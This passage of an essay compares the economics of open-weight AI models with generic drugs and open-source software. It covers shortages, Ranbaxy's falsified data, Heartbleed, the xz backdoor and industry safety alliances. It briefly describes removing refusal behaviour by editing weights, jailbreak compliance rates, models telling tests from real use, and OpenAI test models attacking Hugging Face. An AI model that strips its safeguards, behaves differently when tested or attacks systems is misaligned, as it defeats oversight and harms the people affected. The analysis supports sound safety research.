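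Under its policy at that time, Anthropic might lower its protections if another developer passed one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's addition to the risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI's framework allowed a similar adjustment if the company announced it, judged that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and kept stronger safeguards than the other developer.

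The reasoning holds if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, but Williams and colleagues object that a lab can rarely establish this. The lab may overestimate a rival's model or miss the rival's undisclosed safeguards. Attackers may not know about the weaker model, or may find it harder to use. They might also combine two models with different strengths.

The argument fails altogether for some harms. As more people use careless models, bad medical advice hurts more of them, no matter who was careless first. If one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, adding a second like it roughly doubles the chance of an escape. Williams and colleagues doubt that a regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

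Such clauses let free copies affect safety by a route other than profits. An open-weight model that matches a closed one after four months, with safeguards that users can remove, may meet the condition for relaxing the closed model's protections. A lab that took full advantage of the clause could then drop its most expensive safeguards at about the time its margin disappeared. OpenAI's promise to remain stricter than the other developer would limit how far it could go, but it could keep that promise with very few safeguards if the other model had none that worked.

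## Product safety after copies took the market

A lab that loses its profit margin has to fund safety work some other way or do less of it. Makers of old generic medicines and maintainers of free software that companies depend on have been in that position for decades. Most of what they supply is sound, but both have had serious failures that their users could not have noticed in advance.

### Why injectable drugs run short

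Sterile injectables are drugs that hospitals give by needle or drip, such as anaesthetics and chemotherapy. The factory must keep microbes and particles out of every vial, which is expensive, and a hospital cannot tell from the vial how well the factory did this. Woodcock and Wosinska, two FDA officials, argued in 2013 that so many of these drugs run short because of "the inability of the market to observe and reward quality" (quoted in Policy & Medicine's *FDA Drug Shortages*).

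Suppose two firms are approved to sell the same drug, and each charges $3 a vial, which just covers its costs. One starts spending 20 cents more per vial on new equipment and staff training. If it charges $3.20, a purchasing group that sees two identical products gives the contract to the other firm. If it stays at $3, it loses 20 cents on every vial. The firm that spends nothing extra is more profitable until its production line fails.

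When a production line fails, the firm has to stop and repair it. Few factories make any one injectable, and the others need months to expand, so hospitals run short of the drug. Woodcock and Wosinska add that the FDA has to be flexible with makers of essential drugs for patients' sake, which may encourage those makers to take more risks with quality.

In 2023, FDA inspectors in India reported that employees of Intas Pharmaceuticals had poured acid over quality records to keep anyone from reviewing them. According to Schulman and Kellermann (2026), in *Substandard Generic Drugs*, the plant was one of only two sources of the cancer drug cisplatin for the United States, and a shortage of several months followed. They cite an FDA estimate that quality concerns account for more than 60 percent of generic drug shortages.

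Drug shortages have since become fewer but much longer, according to an analysis of the FDA's shortage list by US Pharmacopeia, a standards body, reported in CIDRAP's *US drug shortages have declined but now drag on*. The pharmacists' society ASHP keeps a broader count, which AJMC (2026) reports.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Shortages under way, ASHP count | 323 in early 2024 | 227 in the second quarter of 2026 |
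| Drugs on the FDA list | 98 in 2024 | 75 in 2025 |
| Average length of a shortage, FDA list | About 2 years in 2019 | 5.3 years in 2025 |
| Sterile injectables' share of shortages | 73% in 2011 | 71% in 2025 |

*New drug shortages hit 20-year low* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that ASHP found 89 new drug shortages in 2025, the fewest since 2006. But ASHP's count of ongoing shortages then rose for three consecutive quarters. Manufacturing problems at a key supplier of ifosfamide, a chemotherapy drug, caused one of the worst new shortages.

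Shortages normally raise prices and attract new sellers, but that has not happened with generic injectables. Those in shortage cost $20 on average in 2025, compared with $169 for those in good supply, and nearly half of the scarce ones cost less than $5. Part of that gap may only reflect the age of the drugs. Still, five common injectables, including epinephrine and lidocaine, have been in shortage for more than ten years. McGovern (2026), in *Why 5 Injectable Drugs Have Been in Shortage*, attributes this to low prices combined with dependence on a single country for key ingredients. Not every shortage starts with neglect, though. Jeffries (2026), in *Cancer drug shortages worsen*, blames rising demand and disruptions at Pfizer.

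### Ranbaxy's false records

When a drug runs short, people at least know that something has gone wrong. Ranbaxy, once one of India's largest drug companies, instead hid its problems by falsifying data and kept selling its drugs. In 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling adulterated drugs from two Indian plants and lying to the FDA, and agreed to pay $500 million.

Part of the fraud involved stability tests. A drug company has to store samples and test them every few months to show that the medicine will last until its expiry date. Ranbaxy ran some of these tests within days of each other, or on the same day, and gave the FDA false dates.

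This was exposed by a whistleblower who had worked at the company, Dinesh Thakur, and not by a patient or pharmacist (Thomas, 2025, *Study finds significantly higher adverse events in generic drugs imported from India*). He went to the FDA in 2005, almost eight years before the guilty plea. In the meantime the agency blocked imports of about 30 Ranbaxy drugs, but in November 2011 it let the company launch the first generic version of Lipitor from another plant. A year later Ranbaxy recalled batches that might have contained glass particles. In Klein and Leffler's terms, customers had almost no chance of discovering a year of careless manufacturing, so even a generous price might not have kept the company honest.

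### Comparing drugs by place of manufacture

One fraud cannot show whether cheap generics are worse in general. *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?* (Noh, Gray and colleagues, 2025) compared drugs from American factories with equivalent drugs from poorer countries. The FDA treats a drug's factory as confidential, so the researchers worked out the location from a database of drug labels. They matched drugs by active ingredient, form (such as a tablet) and how they are taken.

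A study compared 1,284 drugs from emerging economies, 93 percent of them Indian, with 1,159 equivalents from advanced economies, according to Rheumatology Republic's *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks*. The researchers counted reports to the FDA of patients who were hospitalized, became disabled or died after taking each drug. Indian-made drugs had 54 percent more of these reports than their American equivalents after adjustment for sales volume and other factors, according to the Kelley School of Business. Drugs that had been on the market for years, which face the most price competition, accounted for the whole difference.

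The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, which represents 23 large drug makers, rejected the study, as reported in ThePrint's *Top pharma alliance refutes 'ill-researched' US study* (2025). The alliance objected that the FDA's database records suspected rather than proven causes and may hold several reports of one event. It also said that side effects mostly come from the active ingredient, wherever the drug is made. The matching largely answers that last objection, because both drugs in each comparison had the same active ingredient.

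George Ball, who co-wrote the study, argued in his *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* (2025) that if the database's errors were random, they would have hidden a difference between countries and could not have created one. But the errors may not be random. Manufacturers file many of the reports themselves, as Thakur told ThePrint, and a careless company might file fewer, so the real gap could be larger than 54 percent. It could also be smaller, if the pharmacies that buy Indian drugs serve sicker patients. The figure also doesn't measure how common such events are. The data are old, too: the drugs were sold between 2009 and 2018, according to Bloomberg Law's *India Pharma Group Blasts Study Linking Drugs to Safety Risk* (2025). Thakur calls that one of the industry's worst periods, and the alliance says the share of Indian inspections with the worst result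 fell from 23 percent in 2014 to 11 percent in 2024.

Thin margins alone cannot explain the result, because the American factories were selling the same old drugs into the same market. One difference is that the FDA gives American plants little or no notice of inspections, while plants in India have usually had weeks or months to prepare. Ball and his colleagues studied a pilot programme in which the FDA inspected Indian plants unannounced. The odds of the worst inspection result were almost three and a half times as high as in earlier announced visits to the same plants. For example, if one in ten announced inspections had ended that way, more than one in four unannounced inspections would. Some plants may have got worse between the two visits, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed. But the study supports the idea that low prices harm quality most where inspectors are easiest to fool.

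### Why most generics are safe

Schulman and Kellermann, both critics of the current system, write that most generic drugs are safe but a troubling minority are not. They report tests of 228 products from American wholesalers, covering 13 medicines. About 73 percent raised no quality concerns, 12 percent raised some, and 15 percent raised major ones, such as lead or a tablet that dissolved too fast. The 13 medicines were not a random sample, and Valisure, which published the results, sells drug testing.

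Large comparisons of patient records in Austria and the United States have found that people generally do about as well on generics as on brands. These averages can hide a few bad manufacturers, but they show that commodity pricing did not ruin the product as a whole. The most likely reason is regulation. A company cannot sell a generic in the United States until the FDA has approved both the drug and the factory, and the threat of an import ban gives manufacturers a reason to maintain quality even if customers never notice defects.

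That threat has gaps. As of 2022, the FDA had not inspected 61 percent of foreign plants in the previous five years, and unlike European laboratories, it does not routinely test the drugs themselves. It also has to weigh safety against supply. After contaminated Chinese heparin, a blood thinner, was linked to 238 American deaths in 2008, the agency became stricter with foreign factories, and shortages of more than 200 medicines followed.

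Woodcock and Wosinska proposed that the FDA publish a measure of each manufacturer's quality for buyers to see, much like the grades that restaurants display, according to GaBI Online's *Drug shortages linked to quality control costs*. Ball's group later tested a similar scheme in an experiment with thousands of consumers and pharmacists. When shown both a drug's country and its star rating, people preferred a five-star Chinese or Indian drug to a three-star American one. Participants were not spending their own money, but the result suggests that buyers would reward quality if somebody measured it.

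### Heartbleed and the developer of OpenSSL

Nobody has to approve free software before people use it. OpenSSL is a free program that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites. In early 2014 some of the world's richest companies relied on it, but it had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations.

That April, a Google engineer and the Finnish security company Codenomicon independently found a flaw in OpenSSL that became known as Heartbleed. One of OpenSSL's features let a computer check that another was still connected by sending it a short message and asking for it back. The sender also stated the message's length, which OpenSSL did not verify. An attacker could send one letter, say that it was 64,000 letters long, and get back whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

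About half a million websites were vulnerable. The faulty code had been open for anyone to read for two years. One attacker used the flaw to take the social insurance numbers of about 900 Canadian taxpayers from the national tax agency.

### Ten firms and one fix

Suppose ten companies use the same free program, and a flaw in it will cost each of them $3 million unless somebody spends $10 million on a fix. The fix would save the ten companies $30 million in total, but a company that paid for it alone would spend $10 million to save itself $3 million, so none of them does.

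If all ten companies split the $10 million cost of the fix, each pays $1 million and ends up $2 million better off. But any one of them would be $3 million better off if the other nine paid, so each has a reason to free ride. The fix is still worth buying if only four companies contribute $2.5 million each, but three would have to pay about $3.3 million each, more than they would gain. So up to six companies can refuse to pay and the fix will still be worthwhile for the rest, and every company would prefer to be among those that refuse.

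Companies that sell commodities have even less reason to pay. If the fix saves all ten the same amount and they compete on price, most of the saving goes to their customers. But a single large user that stood to lose $12 million would pay for the whole fix, and the other nine would get it free. Red Hat did some of its work on Linux for similar reasons.

It took the public embarrassment of Heartbleed to get the companies to act together. Within three weeks the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, had set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative. A dozen companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years. The money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers, among other things. The sums were trivial for the donors, which suggests that cost had little to do with the earlier neglect.

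### The xz backdoor

Ten years later an attacker exploited the same kind of neglect. A single unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained xz, a free file-compression program included in most Linux systems. From 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan sent useful improvements, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow. Collin gave Jia Tan a share of control. In early 2024 Jia Tan released versions containing a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on many Linux servers over the internet.

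Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the xz backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that logins to a test machine took about half a second longer than they should have. The backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable systems that most companies run. Freund could trace the delay to its cause because the code was open, which is a strong argument for openness. But he came across the backdoor by chance, and nobody was paying him to audit xz.

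Funding has grown since Heartbleed, usually after a scare. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) replaced the Core Infrastructure Initiative in 2020. After a serious flaw was found in Log4j, another widely used free program, companies pledged more than $30 million in 2022 towards a $150 million plan. Germany has paid maintainers out of taxes since 2022, which avoids free riding because taxpayers cannot opt out. In April 2026 Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups as part of Project Glasswing.

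The European Union has taken another approach. Under its Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027, companies that sell digital products will be responsible for flaws in the free components they use. In the example, each company would then face a legal penalty as well as the $3 million loss, so fewer would choose to wait for the others.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Commodity model weights would share problems with both generic drugs and open-source software. Buyers cannot see how safe a model is, and users of a free model would all benefit from safety work that each would rather leave to others. The weights would also lack some of the remedies available in those industries. Ranbaxy could recall its tablets, and OpenSSL's developers released a corrected version on the day Heartbleed became public. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a safer version,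 but it cannot make anyone delete the old one.

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, thinks people make too much of this. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), he makes Kannegieter's point that a lab can only cut off its own customers, and adds that Hugging Face already hosts two million open models. He thinks the software around a model matters more, because it determines what the model can see and do. One developer can build a nurse-advice line and another a telephone scam from the same weights. But careful surrounding software protects only the users of an honest developer, because a scammer can write his own.

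Users can also remove the safeguards inside a model. One popular method is to compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the pattern associated with refusal, and edit the weights to suppress it. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* found thousands of such altered models on Hugging Face.

Copied weights are easier to check than copied drugs in one respect. Each batch of tablets can have its own defects, so inspectors have to keep returning to the factory, whereas one good test of a model covers every unaltered copy because the files are identical.

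### What open-weight developers test

How thorough that test is depends on the developer, because there is no shared standard for when a model is safe enough to publish, according to Transformer. OpenAI was unusually careful with gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. It delayed the release for more testing and retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyberattacks, to see what a determined misuser could get out of it. The retrained model still fell below OpenAI's threshold for high risk. OpenAI could pay for this work from its sales of closed models.

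Other developers seem to have taken less care. In September 2025 CAISI tested DeepSeek's models with a common jailbreak. The most secure of them complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. CAISI is not a neutral judge of Chinese competitors. The figure also matters mostly for companies that offer such models to the public, because a skilled misuser would remove the safeguards.

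The developers of free models also earn little from them. Krikorian cites a Mozilla report that found open models do about a third of the world's AI work but bring in about 4 percent of the revenue. That share is within the range implied by AISI's prices, and it leaves developers little to spend on testing unless a cloud business, an investor or a state funds them.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a rule similar to drug approval, in which developers may release weights only after demonstrating safety, with stronger proof required for greater risks. This would require reliable tests, which are getting harder to run. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Drug inspections have a similar weakness when factories know about them in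 advance.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

In July 2026 Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which is now part of the Linux Foundation and most resembles the group that formed after Heartbleed. The alliance builds on OpenSSF's work and aims to fix and disclose vulnerabilities with open tools, according to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that it had more than 120 members within about a week.

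The immediate argument for it came from the attack by OpenAI's test models on Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware reports that safeguards on several closed models blocked Hugging Face's staff from analysing the attack. They instead ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines, without a lab's filters, and went through more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions.

The alliance pools work more than money. It asks members for tools, models, research and help with standards, according to Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*. Its most concrete proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect confidential reports of AI incidents and near misses, warn the parties affected, and turn repeated failures into recommended controls. Developers would learn from one another's mistakes, but customers would not see who had made them, so a careless firm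 would lose no business. Firms could also free ride by learning from others' reports without filing their own, because the firm that reports does the work and takes the risk of a leak.

Nvidia resembles the large user in the example, because most models run on its chips. None of the three leading American labs was a founding member of the alliance, but they contribute, along with Microsoft and several charities, to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which has raised more than $10 million for independent research since October 2023. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $10 million in less than an hour and a half.

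### Who wants the safer version

Medicines are a poor comparison for AI because the two differ in who gets hurt. A bad generic mainly harms the person who takes it. Patients, doctors and insurers all want a better one, so buyers would choose the careful manufacturer if generics had honest star ratings.

A public safety rating for AI models would help fraudsters find the model with the weakest safeguards as well as helping banks avoid it. Free software is a closer parallel to AI because its flaws can also hurt people who didn't choose it. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, hurt taxpayers who had never heard of the software. But the tax agency that used OpenSSL wanted the corrected version as soon as it existed, while a fraudster will never switch to a model with better safeguards.

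Loss-of-control harm is more like a contaminated batch. A company doesn't want its AI agent to attack strangers, and if there were a risk of that, it would probably replace the model with a safer one that was free and easy to install. For this kind of harm, shared testing and timely warnings could do for open-weight models much of what they do for medicines and free software, if somebody pays for them.
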